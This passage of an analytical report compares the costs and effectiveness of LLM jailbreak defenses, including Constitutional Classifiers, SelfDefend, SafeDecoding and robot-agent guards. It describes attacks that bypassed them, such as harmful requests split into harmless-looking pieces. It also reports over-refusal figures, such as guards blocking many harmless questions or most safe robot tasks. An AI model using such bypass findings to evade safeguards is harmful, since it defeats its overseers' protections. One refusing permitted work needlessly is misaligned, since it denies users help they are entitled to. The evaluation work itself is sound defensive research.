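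A hospital or law firm that has promised its clients not to store their data elsewhere may be unable to use the model at all under the rule. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, written for business customers, describes safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" as adjacent concepts under the new policy. Anthropic acknowledged that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers" but did not quantify them. It would be useful to know how many customers turned down Fable 5 because of retention, but only Anthropic and its cloud partners could supply that number.

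### Fewer blocks in Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic's later figures show a large drop in interventions, though their baselines differ. Kelly quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1 than with the previous safeguards on Fable 5. Kelly then describes this as 60% fewer false positives, but interventions also include correct blocks.

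The rules had also changed to let Fable 5.1 identify software vulnerabilities, though not develop exploits for them. Some of the reduction in interventions therefore came from permitting more uses, and would have happened even if the classifier had not become more accurate.

The "previous safeguards" presumably included the July classifier, which had increased flags on coding. If that classifier had doubled cybersecurity interventions, a 60% cut would leave them at 80% of the June level. If it had raised them by 10%, the same cut would leave them at 44% of that level. Without a figure for the July increase, nobody outside Anthropic can calculate how much better off users were than at launch.

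For Fable 5.2, Anthropic reported about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing on its chat app, Claude Code and Cowork, its app for office tasks. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If these were the only two categories, the cybersecurity share c of Fable 5.1's blocks would follow from

60c + 40(1 − c) = 55,

which gives c = 0.75. About three quarters of the blocks would then have been in cybersecurity. Rounding and the smaller categories make this a rough estimate, but it suggests that improvements there now matter most to the average user. It may also explain why Anthropic did not charge for early cybersecurity blocks, where by its own account false positives were more common than in biology.

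Pogorelec reports that Anthropic said the safeguards in Fable 5.2 were as robust as those in Fable 5.1. If so, users gained a great deal without any loss of security. Testing the claim would require giving both versions the same attacks and harmless requests.

Outsiders can at least measure how often a defense blocks harmless requests. An anonymous tester did so in June by sending academic multiple-choice questions to Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 as a control, and published the results as *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*. The tester warns that the rates are a snapshot, because Anthropic can retune the classifier on its servers without changing the model. Repeating the same questions after each update would have shown how the rate of wrong blocks changed, including the size of the July increase, which Anthropic did not quantify.

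## What the papers that introduce defenses report about cost

Anthropic published few figures on the upkeep of Fable 5's classifiers. Papers that introduce a defense usually include more cost figures, but each research team chooses which costs to measure and what to compare them with, so the reported cost of the same defense can vary from almost nothing to a lot.

Five papers on four defenses show how much cost reporting varies. *LLMs Can Defend Themselves Against Jailbreaking in a Practical Manner* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposed the idea behind SelfDefend, and *SelfDefend* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied it in full. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that changes how a model picks the first words of its answer. The other two papers, by Sharma and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues, describe two generations of Anthropic's Constitutional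 Classifiers.

| Defense | Attack success | Harmless requests | Task quality | Delay or compute | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfDefend, first paper | Three attacks tried by hand | One prompt | None | "Negligible" delay, no timings | None |
| SelfDefend, full paper | Ten attacks, six models | 805 ordinary prompts | None | Extra delay in seconds, no compute | Size of training set |
| SafeDecoding | Six attacks, five models | No separate rate in the main results | Two benchmarks | Time per token, as a ratio | Size of training set |
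| Constitutional Classifiers (2025) | Automated and human attacks | 5,000 real conversations, chemistry questions | None | Cost estimated from API prices | Red-team hours and payments |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026) | Human attacks | Real traffic | None | Compute relative to older classifiers | Red-team hours |

All five papers cover attack success in some form, but none reports the cost of maintenance. Sharma and colleagues come closest, reporting that they paid outside testers $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours of attacks, or about $20 an hour. That figure covers one round of testing and excludes the cost of the staff who ran the program, read the reports and retrained the classifiers.

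The missing task-quality results matter less for guards than for other defenses, because a guard does not change the answers it lets through. Xu and colleagues measured how SafeDecoding, which does change answers, affects task quality.

### SelfDefend's extra delay

In a table of earlier work, Zhang and colleagues mark the original papers on SmoothLLM, Llama Guard, SelfDefend and In-Context Defense (ICD) as not measuring inference cost. For SelfDefend, this is true only of the first paper, the one they cite. In that paper, Wu and colleagues promised a negligible delay for normal prompts but gave no timings. Their only harmless test prompt was a random sentence repeated five times.

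The full SelfDefend paper contains detailed timings, so the claim is wrong about that defense. This is a good reason to check the other three entries before repeating them. SafeDecoding is not on the list, and its paper also includes timings.

In SelfDefend, a second model checks the request while the first model answers it, and the answer is held back until the second model outputs "No", meaning it found nothing harmful. Wang, Wu and colleagues found that in three of four setups with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, more than 95% of ordinary prompts had no extra delay. The share was about 80% in the fourth, where GPT-3.5 first summarized the user's intention.

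Users may notice the check even when it adds no delay to the complete answer. If an answer takes ten seconds and the check takes two, the answer finishes at the same time as before, but its first words may appear up to two seconds late. The team did not report time to first token separately.

The team also trained Llama 2 7B as a cheaper checker, using 38,961 prompts labeled by GPT-4. One version looks for harmful passages and the other for harmful intentions. On ordinary prompts, the first added an average delay of about zero and the second 0.008 seconds. The team's comparison with other defenses lists longer delays, 0.032 and 0.077 seconds, because it averages over eleven kinds of input, ten of them attacks. If each kind counts equally, the second version delayed attacks by about 0.084 seconds, around ten times its delay on ordinary prompts. Since real traffic is nearly all harmless, the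 comparison makes SelfDefend look slower than most users would find it.

Wang, Wu and colleagues call SelfDefend low-cost but don't measure how much computation it uses. The defense has a second model read every request, and running both models at once shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, SelfDefend raised the average input from 67 to 214 tokens and the average output from 504 to 532.

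The two studies also disagree about harmless requests. With the trained checkers, Mistral 7B answered 94% to 96% of ordinary prompts, compared with 97% without a defense. Zhang and colleagues found that a slightly newer Mistral 7B with SelfDefend fully refused 68% of ordinary requests and 81% of XSTest's harmless questions.

They probably tested a different defense under the same name. The first paper has no trained checker, so a team following it would have the protected model check its own requests, and small models can do this poorly. Even GPT-3.5 let through 96% of the prompts from one attack when asked to point out harmful passages. The low refusal rates in the full paper therefore apply only to SelfDefend with a capable or specially trained checker.

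### SafeDecoding's two delay figures

SafeDecoding needs a second copy of the model, called the expert, which its developers train to refuse 36 harmful requests. For each of the first two tokens of an answer, both copies calculate how likely each possible token is. SafeDecoding combines the results as

P = p + α(p′ − p),

where p is the original model's probability, p′ is the expert's and α is 3. If the original gives a refusal word a 10% chance and the expert gives it 30%, the word gets 10 + 3 × 20 = 70%, before a final step rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. After two tokens, the original model continues alone. The method relies on the tendency of an answer that begins with a refusal to remain one.

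Xu and colleagues found that SafeDecoding increased the time per token by 7% on Vicuna and 3% on Llama 2, and they called this overhead negligible. Wang, Wu and colleagues found that their defense added 0.869 seconds per response, more than any other defense they timed except SmoothLLM.

These results may be compatible. A delay of 0.869 seconds is 7% of a twelve-second answer, but to match the 3% overhead on Llama 2, the answer would have to take 29 seconds. Time per token also doesn't account for changes in answer length. If a defense makes an answer 10% longer, the user waits about 10% longer even if each token takes the same time.

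The effect on quality also differed between the models, with Llama 2 losing more although it had much less to gain from the defense. On MT-Bench, where a model grades answers from 1 to 10, Llama 2's score fell from 6.38 to 6.07 and Vicuna's from 6.70 to 6.63. The average success rate of the six attacks fell from 10% to under 1% on Llama 2 and from 83% to 4% on Vicuna.

The attack success rates may be somewhat too low. A keyword search counted every answer containing a refusal phrase as a failed attack, and SafeDecoding encourages answers that start with one. Xu and colleagues found that in 31 of 250 responses the model first refused and then helped anyway. They also had GPT-4 rate how harmful the answers were from 1 to 5. On Vicuna, the average scores for the six attacks ranged from 3.6 to 4.9 without SafeDecoding and from 1.1 to 1.4 with it, so most of the improvement was probably real.

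### What rival teams measured

Teams that introduce a defense often measure how long older ones take, for comparison. The table lists the extra delays that Wang, Wu and colleagues reported, averaged mostly over attacks, and the ratios that Xu and colleagues reported for Llama 2. The last column lists the response times that Zhang and colleagues reported for ordinary requests on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Defense | Extra delay | Time per token, relative to no defense | Total response time |
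|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 s | 1.00 | 12.5 s |
| SelfDefend | 0.03–0.08 s | not tested | 13.5 s |
| In-Context Defense | 0.06 s | 1.01 | 10.2 s |
| Perplexity filter | 0.17 s | 0.88 | 13.4 s |
| Llama Guard | 0.51 s | not tested | 12.4 s |
| SafeDecoding | 0.87 s | 1.03 | not tested |
| SmoothLLM | 21.8 s | not tested | 75.2 s |

SmoothLLM is by far the slowest wherever it was tested, but the order of the others varies. SelfDefend has the shortest delay in its own paper, while in the last column only SmoothLLM is slower. Zhang and colleagues may have run the check before the answer instead of alongside it, which would remove SelfDefend's main advantage.

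In-Context Defense shortened the total response time because it reduced the average answer from 504 to 408 tokens. The shorter answers may also be lower in quality. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the same method reduced Llama 2's MT-Bench score from 6.38 to 3.96, although it slightly raised Vicuna's.

Two other apparent time savings are unlikely to be real. A perplexity filter can't make a model write faster. Its ratio of 0.88 probably reflects blocked prompts, because most prompts in that timing test were attacks. Llama Guard was 0.1 seconds faster than no defense, a difference small enough to be chance.

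None of the three teams timed circuit breakers, a training method that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. Wang, Wu and colleagues say, based on its design, that it causes no delay. This is plausible because the retrained model runs like the original, but changing a model can make its answers worse. Some newer papers include timings, including the 2026 papers on LR-Guard and Capability-Routed Guard.

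### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have the most complete cost figures of the defenses in the first table. A language model generates training examples from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content, and the developers train two classifiers on those examples. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the protected model's answer as it is generated.

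Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of the classifiers reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers also increased compute costs by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

All three figures describe a system that covered only chemical weapons and was tested only against automated attacks. The paper's best-known result, that no one found a universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours of human testing, comes from an earlier prototype that refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Sharma and colleagues state this and call the prototype's refusal rate impractically high. But a reader who sees only the abstract could easily think that one system had both the prototype's security and the later system's costs.

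The team also ran improved classifiers on a sample of prompts from the human testing. These classifiers stopped more of the attacks than the prototype did and wrongly flagged about 1.74% of traffic. This is weaker evidence than a new round of human testing would be, because the testers had designed their prompts to beat the prototype and had no chance to adapt to the improved classifiers.

The 86% starting point is high partly because the team kept only automated attacks that worked on a version of the model without safety training. On a random tenth of the human testers' prompts, the model with safety training but no classifiers had an attack success rate of about 14%, which the prototype's two classifiers reduced to 0.5%. The classifiers cut the rate by a factor of 20 on the automated attacks and 28 on the human testers' prompts, but the drops were 82 and 14 percentage points.

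### Where the 23.7% comes from

Sharma and colleagues estimated the compute overhead from API prices instead of measuring it. They sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, which averaged 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. The input classifier has to read all the input, and the output classifier has to read all the output. Both classifiers are versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, while the protected model is the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

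At the time, Sonnet's list price was $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and Haiku's was $0.80 per million input tokens. At those prices, an average exchange would cost 6.7 cents for Sonnet and 1.6 cents for the classifiers, an overhead of about 23.8%. This is almost exactly the published figure, but prices include profit margins and may not reflect the actual amount of computation.

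The overhead also depends on the mix of input and output, because the classifiers process text but generate almost none. For a 500-token prompt and a 2,000-token answer, the same calculation gives an overhead of about 6%. The 23.7% figure is higher because the average exchange contained over 30 times as much input as output, probably from long documents and earlier turns of the conversation.

### The 0.38-point rise in refusals

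The rise amounts to 19 of 5,000 conversations, and whether it is statistically significant depends on the test. A test that treats the refusal rates with and without classifiers as coming from two separate samples would find no significant difference if the undefended model refused more than about 0.8% of conversations.

But classifiers can only add refusals to those the model already makes. If both rates come from the same conversations, the classifiers caused all 19 extra refusals. There is little doubt that the classifiers increase refusals, but how large the increase would be in other traffic is uncertain.

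The increase was much larger for people who ask about chemistry. The classifiers flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level test, and 1.5% of the easier ones in MMLU. On chemistry questions from ordinary users in WildChat, the model refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. At a fixed catch rate, larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of the harmless test questions, so a developer could reduce these refusals by paying for more compute.

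### How the second version works

After the first version, attackers found ways to split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, for example by scattering it through a program and asking the model to reassemble it. Cunningham and colleagues first responded with the exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It was more secure than their version of the older classifiers but used 50% more compute, because a Haiku-sized model now also had to read the answers.

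They then reduced the cost in two stages. A cascade with a small classifier in front of a larger one came first, and the final system replaced the small classifier with a probe. The final system handles an exchange as follows:

1. While Claude reads the request and writes the answer, the probe calculates a score from the model's activations at each token. It keeps a running average, so that a single odd word doesn't set it off.
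2. If the average stays below a threshold, the system does nothing more. If it rises above the threshold, the system escalates the exchange to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. This happened with about 5.5% of traffic.
3. The system combines the two scores as 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.
4. If the combined score is above a second threshold, the system blocks the answer.

A positive score means the exchange is more likely harmful than harmless. If the probe scores an escalated exchange at 2 and the classifier scores it at −3, the combined score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. With a threshold of zero, the exchange would pass, although the probe alone would have blocked it.

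The probe needs very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

Training the probe is harder because each training label describes a whole exchange, while the probe scores each token. A harmful answer may begin with a harmless introduction, and ordinary training would teach the probe to score the introduction as harmful too. The team therefore gave more weight to the tokens with the highest scores. This doesn't penalize the probe for scoring a harmless introduction as harmless, but it heavily penalizes even one confident false alarm in a harmless exchange.

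Keeping the probe's score in the final decision makes the system more accurate than using the probe only as a filter. On recorded attacks, the probe and the classifier agreed less closely in their scores than two separate classifiers did, so each can correct the other's mistakes. The best weighted combination of their scores let through fewer attacks than either alone. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit because the team chose the weights on the same attacks it used for the test, but equal weights did nearly as well.

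### Results of the human testing

The paper compares four systems. Compute figures are relative to the team's implementation of the older classifiers, which counts as 100. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Compute | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on production traffic |
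|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The one serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and no attack got answers to all eight questions that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

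The final system had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities, but one case is weak evidence. At the older classifiers' rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. At the cascade's rate, the average would be 1.7, so the test can't show that the final system is more secure than the cascade. It does suggest that the large saving in compute did not cause a large loss of security.

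The conditions also changed between tests. The four systems protected three different Claude models, and before testing the cascade, the team replaced four of the eight questions and offered larger rewards for universal jailbreaks. A bounty program also doesn't attract every kind of attacker. Experts working outside it found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

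### What "40x" and "about 1%" are compared with

Cunningham and colleagues state that the final system reduces compute by a factor of 40, while Anthropic puts the added compute at roughly 1%. These figures have different baselines. The factor of 40 is relative to the exchange classifier (150 / 3.5 = 43), and the 1% is relative to the compute the undefended model uses.

The same system uses 29 times less compute than the older classifiers and 8 times less than the cascade. The paper names the exchange classifier as the baseline for its reported factor, but the factor is easy to quote without the baseline. A reader who took it as the reduction in compute from the older classifiers would overestimate the improvement by half.

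The figures in the paper are consistent with each other. The cascade sent about 10% of traffic to its second classifier, which accounted for 23% of the 27.8 units, or 6.4 units. Running that classifier on all traffic would therefore take about 64 units. The final system runs a similar classifier on 5.5% of traffic, which gives 3.5 units, the published figure.

The 1% figure is also plausible, because if the older classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of the undefended model, 3.5% of that would be about 0.8%. This is only a rough check, because Cunningham and colleagues' implementation of the older classifiers used a smaller model to read the answers and protected a different Claude model.

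The 1% overhead applies only to traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, while the 0.05% refusal rate comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Overhead is a share of the protected model's cost, so the same classifier has a lower overhead on a more expensive model. On a model that cost a fifth as much to run as Opus 4.0, the same added computation would be an overhead of about 5%.

Some of the reduction in compute is also unrelated to the new design. The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but the team attributes a threefold reduction to the updated second-stage classifier alone. The other changes, including the small classifier in front, would then account for a factor of 1.8.

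The paper also reports that, on recorded attacks, a combination of probe and classifier was more secure than the classifier alone and used 100 times less compute. Since the probe uses almost no compute, the system must have escalated about 1% of exchanges in that setting. In production, it escalated 5.5%, which implies about 18 times less compute than the classifier alone if escalated exchanges are of average length.

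Words such as "negligible" and "viable" also depend on an unstated standard. Sharma and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their classifiers "maintain deployment viability" with 23.7% more compute and a refusal rate 0.38 percentage points higher. A year later, a team with many of the same members wrote that this overhead had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. The overhead had not changed, but the team now had a system with much lower overhead to compare it with.

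### Whether refusals fell from 0.38% to 0.05%

Anthropic describes the change in refusals as a drop of 87%, which is the difference between 0.38 and 0.05 divided by 0.38. But the two figures differ in almost everything except the percent sign:

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Refusals added to the model's own | Everything the classifiers flagged |
| Unit | Conversations | Queries |
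| Sample | 5,000 conversations | One month of traffic |
| Forbidden topics | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Protected model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Result | 0.38 points | 0.05% |

The second version covers more topics, which should produce more flags, so its low rate is more impressive than it looks. But measuring the rate per query instead of per conversation makes it look lower. If every conversation had five queries and the classifiers flagged one query in each affected conversation, a rate of 0.05% per query would be 0.25% per conversation.

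Anthropic also calls the 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries", although it includes any attacks that the classifiers flagged correctly.

The paper's own comparison of the four systems is fairer, because it counts flags per query for all of them. The flag rate fell from 0.073% with the older classifiers to 0.050% with the final system, a drop of about a third. This comparison is still imperfect, because the rates for the earlier systems appear to come from their first week in use, while the rate for the final system comes from a month in which it ran without blocking anything.

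The final system also flagged more queries than the cascade, which flagged 0.036%. If the traffic was similar, replacing the small classifier with a probe reduced compute by a factor of eight but raised refusals by almost 40%, or about 140 more per million queries.

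## Studies that measure several costs of many defenses

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 put many defenses through the same tests and measured their costs as well as attack success. Most of the defenses came from other teams, so the researchers had less reason to favor them. One exception is SelfDefend, which some members of the first study's team had developed.

| Study | Defenses | Protected models | Harmful inputs | Harmless inputs | Other costs measured |
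|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, June 2025 | 13 versions of 9 guards | Llama-3-8B, Vicuna-13B | Nine jailbreak attacks | 805 ordinary instructions, 1,000 OR-Bench prompts | Delay, GPU memory |
| Zhang and colleagues, July 2026 | 11 | Six small open models | XSTest's 200 harmful questions | XSTest's 250 harmless questions, ordinary user questions | Accuracy, tokens, time, energy |
| Mia and colleagues, September 2026 | 16 | Qwen3.5-4B, Llama-3.1-8B | XSTest's harmful questions, nine jailbreak attacks, three attacks on agents | XSTest's harmless questions | Answer quality, tokens, time |
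| Wang and colleagues, October 2026 | 12 versions of 6 guards | GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, controlling a simulated robot | Five jailbreak attacks on 300 unsafe instructions | 300 safe household tasks | Tasks completed, latency ratio |

### No defense leads on every measure

In the 2025 study, a different guard came out best on almost every measure. These are the results on Llama-3-8B, with false positives measured on OR-Bench:

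| Measure | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Average attack success rate | GuardReasoner on prompts, 13.5% | SmoothLLM, 30.3% |
| Extra delay | Llama Guard on prompts | GuardReasoner on answers |
| Extra GPU memory | Prompt Guard, Gradient Cuff and SmoothLLM, about zero | GuardReasoner |
| False positives | Perplexity filter | SelfDefend, 22.1% |

GuardReasoner is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it allows or blocks a text. WildGuard, which classifies text without writing out any reasoning, was almost as secure and much faster. When each guard was used to check prompts, the attack success rate with WildGuard was 14.3% on Llama and 18.5% on Vicuna, compared with 13.5% and 15.6% for GuardReasoner. Wang and colleagues ranked Prompt Guard first on a score combining all the measures, although seven other guards had lower attack success rates on Llama.

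A guard that works well on one model can fail on another. GradSafe and Gradient Cuff look for signs of an attack in the protected model's gradients, which describe how its output would change if its parameters or input changed slightly. GradSafe let 64% of attacks through on Llama and 99.5% on Vicuna. Gradient Cuff reduced the attack success rate on Llama from 23.7% to 14.8%, about as much as WildGuard did, but on Vicuna the rate fell only from 64.9% to 41.1%. The researchers attribute this to Vicuna's weaker safety training, which gives such guards a weaker signal.

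The robot study had a similar result. Its six guards work in different ways:

- Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard are trained classifiers.
- MADRA has several language models debate whether an instruction is dangerous.
- RoboGuard translates safety rules into formal logic and asks for a new plan if the robot's plan breaks one.
- AgentSpec compares each action with fixed rules.
- RoboSafe has a language model reason about each action before the robot carries it out.

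With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner and the two classifiers reading only the text of the instruction, Wang and colleagues found:

| Guard | Attacks that bypassed the guard | Attacks that caused harm in the simulator | Safe tasks blocked | Latency ratio on safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41.9% | – | 1 |
| Llama Guard | 40.3% | 17.7% | 2.7% | 1–2.2 |
| EMBGuard | 32.1% | 17.5% | 18.1% | 1–2.2 |
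| MADRA | 47.9% | 24.6% | 5.7% | 4.7 |
| RoboGuard | 92.7% | 23.7% | 3.3% | 15.1 |
| AgentSpec | 79.9% | 31.6% | 3.7% | slightly over 1 |
| RoboSafe | 22.5% | 15.1% | 74.9% | 20.4 |

RoboSafe prevented the most harm, but the robot completed 21% of the safe tasks with it, compared with 59% with Llama Guard and 62% with no guard. RoboSafe's harm rate was only 2.6 percentage points lower than Llama Guard's. The gap was larger with GPT-4o as the planner (5.8% for RoboSafe and 20.1% for Llama Guard), but RoboSafe then blocked 91% of the safe tasks.

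The harm rate also depends on how capable the robot is. Without a guard, the robot failed at more than a third of the safe tasks, so some attacks probably failed because the robot couldn't carry them out. A more capable robot could do more harm with the same guard.

RoboGuard's figures are inconsistent. The researchers define a bypass as an attack during which the guard never intervenes, and by that definition RoboGuard intervened in 7.3% of attacks. It could then have prevented harm in at most 7.3% of them, yet the harm rate fell by 18.2 points. The figures for GPT-4o are also inconsistent, since RoboGuard intervened in 18% of attacks and harm fell by 24 points. The researchers attribute the drop in harm to the guard's requests for new plans. They most likely counted an attack as a bypass if the guard requested a new plan and then let the robot continue. If so, the bypass rate makes RoboGuard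 look much weaker than it is.

### Checking the request, the answer or the plan

The two studies disagree about whether a later check causes fewer false positives. In the chatbot tests, WildGuard flagged more than 10% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts when it read only the prompt, and less than 5% when it also read the answer. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the extra context in the answer. Another likely reason is that the protected model refuses some of these prompts, and a refusal contains nothing harmful to flag. The user still gets no help in those cases, so the lower false positive rate overstates the benefit.

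In the robot tests, checking the finished plan worked worse than checking the instruction. With GPT-4o as the planner, Llama Guard blocked 21.7% of the safe tasks when it read the plan, compared with 2.7% when it read the instruction. It also missed slightly more attacks when it read the plan (44% compared with 40%). Wang and colleagues suggest that a detailed plan contains action verbs that look risky out of context. A list of a robot's movements may hide a harmless purpose that a chatbot's answer would usually make clearer.

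The guards blocked fewer safe tasks and fewer attacks when they were also given a picture of the room. When Llama Guard read the plan, adding the picture reduced the share of safe tasks it blocked from 21.7% to 11.7% but raised the share of attacks it missed from 44% to 66%. EMBGuard changed in the same way. The researchers think the ordinary household scene distracts the guard from the dangerous instruction.

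### Plain harmful requests and jailbreaks give different rankings

Mia and colleagues also ranked an agent with no defense. It came third overall on Qwen, behind Self-Reminder and SafeProbing, and second on Llama, behind Self-Eval. They conclude that the models' own safety training already provides substantial protection.

These rankings use XSTest's plainly worded harmful questions, which the undefended models almost always refused. On Llama, the undefended agent gave harmful help on about five of the 200 questions and Self-Eval on about seven. Self-Eval still ranked first because it refused fewer harmless questions and its answers scored higher.

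The researchers also ran nine jailbreak attacks on Llama, each with 50 harmful goals, but these results don't count toward the rankings. They change the picture considerably:

| Defense on Llama-3.1-8B | ASR, plain requests | ASR, nine jailbreaks | Over-refusal rate | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 34.0% | 8.0% | 13.6 s |
| Self-Eval | 3.5% | 17.8% | 5.2% | 14.4 s |
| SafeProbing | 2.0% | 5.1% | 6.4% | 15.5 s |
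| Self-Reminder | 2.0% | 6.4% | 22.0% | 14.7 s |
| Intention Analysis | 0.5% | 4.2% | 32.4% | 15.7 s |
| Paraphrase | 6.5% | 0.7% | 33.2% | 41.5 s |
| SmoothLLM | 8.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 59.3 s |
| Prompt Guard | 0% | 0% | 100% | 14.2 s |

SafeProbing has the best balance of these. It checks for signs of harmful content while the model is writing and switches to a fixed refusal if it finds any. On Llama, it reduced successful jailbreaks from 153 to 23 out of 450, with no increase in over-refusal and about two seconds of extra delay. On Qwen, it nearly doubled the response time, from 72 to 141 seconds, and raised over-refusal from 2.4% to 7.6%. The nine jailbreak attacks were tested only on Llama, so there is no comparable measure of its benefit on Qwen.

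Paraphrasing made Llama answer more plain harmful requests but stopped nearly all the jailbreaks. Rewording probably destroys the careful construction that a jailbreak depends on, but it may also make a plain harmful request sound more innocent. Zhang and colleagues found that Self-Paraphrase raised the share of unsafe questions that Llama answered from 7.5% to 31.5%, and they called such defenses the least reliable. They tested no jailbreaks, so their conclusion holds only for plain requests.

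A low jailbreak success rate may not reflect harm that an agent does before its final answer. When Mia and colleagues attacked the Llama agent through its planning, Self-Eval kept every final answer harmless, but 94% of the plans were still unsafe, compared with 91% without Self-Eval. Checking the final answer may be enough for an agent that only writes text, but one that sends emails or runs code could do the damage before that check.

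### Refusals, tokens and energy on six models

Zhang and colleagues measured time and energy per question on ordinary user questions. The results for Llama-3.1-8B show how little these costs have to do with safety:

| Defense | Unsafe questions answered | Ordinary questions fully refused | XSTest's harmless questions fully refused | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 1.6% | 4.8% | 12.5 s | 3.0 kJ |
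| Self-Defend | 1.5% | 4.4% | 17.2% | 13.5 s | 3.3 kJ |
| Intention Analysis | 2.0% | 9.1% | 14.0% | 16.4 s | 3.9 kJ |
| Self-Reminder | 3.0% | 2.8% | 11.7% | 11.3 s | 2.8 kJ |
| Perplexity filter | 7.0% | 42.9% | 18.0% | 13.4 s | 3.3 kJ |
| SmoothLLM | 7.0% | 1.6% | 5.2% | 75.2 s | 17.9 kJ |
| Retokenization | 16.5% | 24.3% | 25.3% | 11.4 s | 2.8 kJ |

SmoothLLM raised both time and energy on Llama by about 500%, though the researchers describe the increase in their text only as more than 400%. Time rose by 483% to 510% across all six models because SmoothLLM made each of them generate about six times as much text. A report that covered only memory would show little or no overhead from SmoothLLM.

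A defense can also cost money without slowing responses. PriorityGoal, the long instruction to put safety first, increased the average input on Llama from 67 to 811 tokens but left the response time almost unchanged. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, an API customer's bill would rise by about 27%.

Retokenization, which splits words into unusual pieces to break up engineered strings, was worse than no defense on all three refusal measures. It made Llama answer more than twice as many unsafe questions and refuse nearly a quarter of the ordinary ones. The model probably misunderstood many of the split-up questions. DeepSeek-V2-Lite got worse in the same way, answering 33% of unsafe questions instead of 18% and fully refusing 30% of ordinary ones instead of 1.6%.

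Self-Defend let through the fewest unsafe questions on five of the six models, but its side effects varied widely. On Gemma-2-9B, it stopped every unsafe question but raised the rate of full refusals on XSTest's harmless questions from 6.4% to 53.2%.

Comparisons between the models should use only full refusals, because the figures for partial refusals appear to include full refusals for four of the models but not for Gemma and Mistral. With the perplexity filter, for example, Mistral has 43.3% full refusals and 2.4% partial ones, while Llama has 42.9% and 45.3%.

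In the robot study, a guard's latency ratio depended heavily on the planner. When the planner changed from GPT-4o to DeepSeek-V3.2, RoboSafe's ratio rose from 4.5 to 20.4 and RoboGuard's from 2.8 to 15.1. With GPT-4o, RoboSafe itself averaged 22.8 seconds per safe task, while the trained classifiers took less than a second. Wang and colleagues give no such times for DeepSeek-V3.2, so the higher ratios could come from slower guards or a faster robot.

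### Why the perplexity filter's results differ

The perplexity filter had the fewest false positives of the 13 guards in the 2025 study, but in Zhang and colleagues' tests it fully refused 43% to 45% of ordinary questions. The choice of protected model doesn't explain this difference, because the filter raised the full refusal rate by 41.3 to 42.1 percentage points on all six models. It probably blocked nearly the same questions each time.

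The token counts suggest that the blocked questions were short. A perplexity filter adds nothing to the prompt, yet the average input was longer with the filter on, rising from 37 to 47 tokens on Gemma, for example. The average answer also became 8% to 10% longer on every model, although stock refusals should have made it shorter. Both changes make sense if the averages leave out these short, blocked questions. On Gemma, the blocked questions would then have averaged about 24 tokens, half the average for those that passed. The filter's low measured overhead would therefore apply only to users who got an answer.

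Short texts often have high perplexity because the scoring model has little context for predicting the next word. That would also explain why the filter hardly affected the capability tests, whose questions are mostly long and carefully written. Length can't be the only reason, since the filter raised refusals by only 10 to 14 points on XSTest, whose questions are also short. XSTest's questions are complete, correct sentences, while real users write fragments and make typing errors.

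The threshold is the most likely cause of the difference between the studies. Wang and colleagues set theirs at the highest perplexity among 100 requests, so one unusual request can make the filter lenient. Zhang and colleagues do not report their threshold or the model they used to calculate perplexity, and the two teams cite different papers as the source of the filter. The test prompts probably contributed too, because a language model wrote the OR-Bench prompts and text from language models tends to have low perplexity.

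The filter reduced the share of unsafe questions answered by at most 3.5 points on any model, and with it the assistant refused more than two in five ordinary questions. Zhang and colleagues still recommend rule-based defenses such as this filter as often "the safest default" for general-purpose assistants, because they preserve accuracy and add little delay. The small safety gain and frequent refusals are evidence against that recommendation. A more lenient threshold would solve the refusal problem, but in the 2025 study the lenient filter stopped almost nothing except GCG's unreadable strings.

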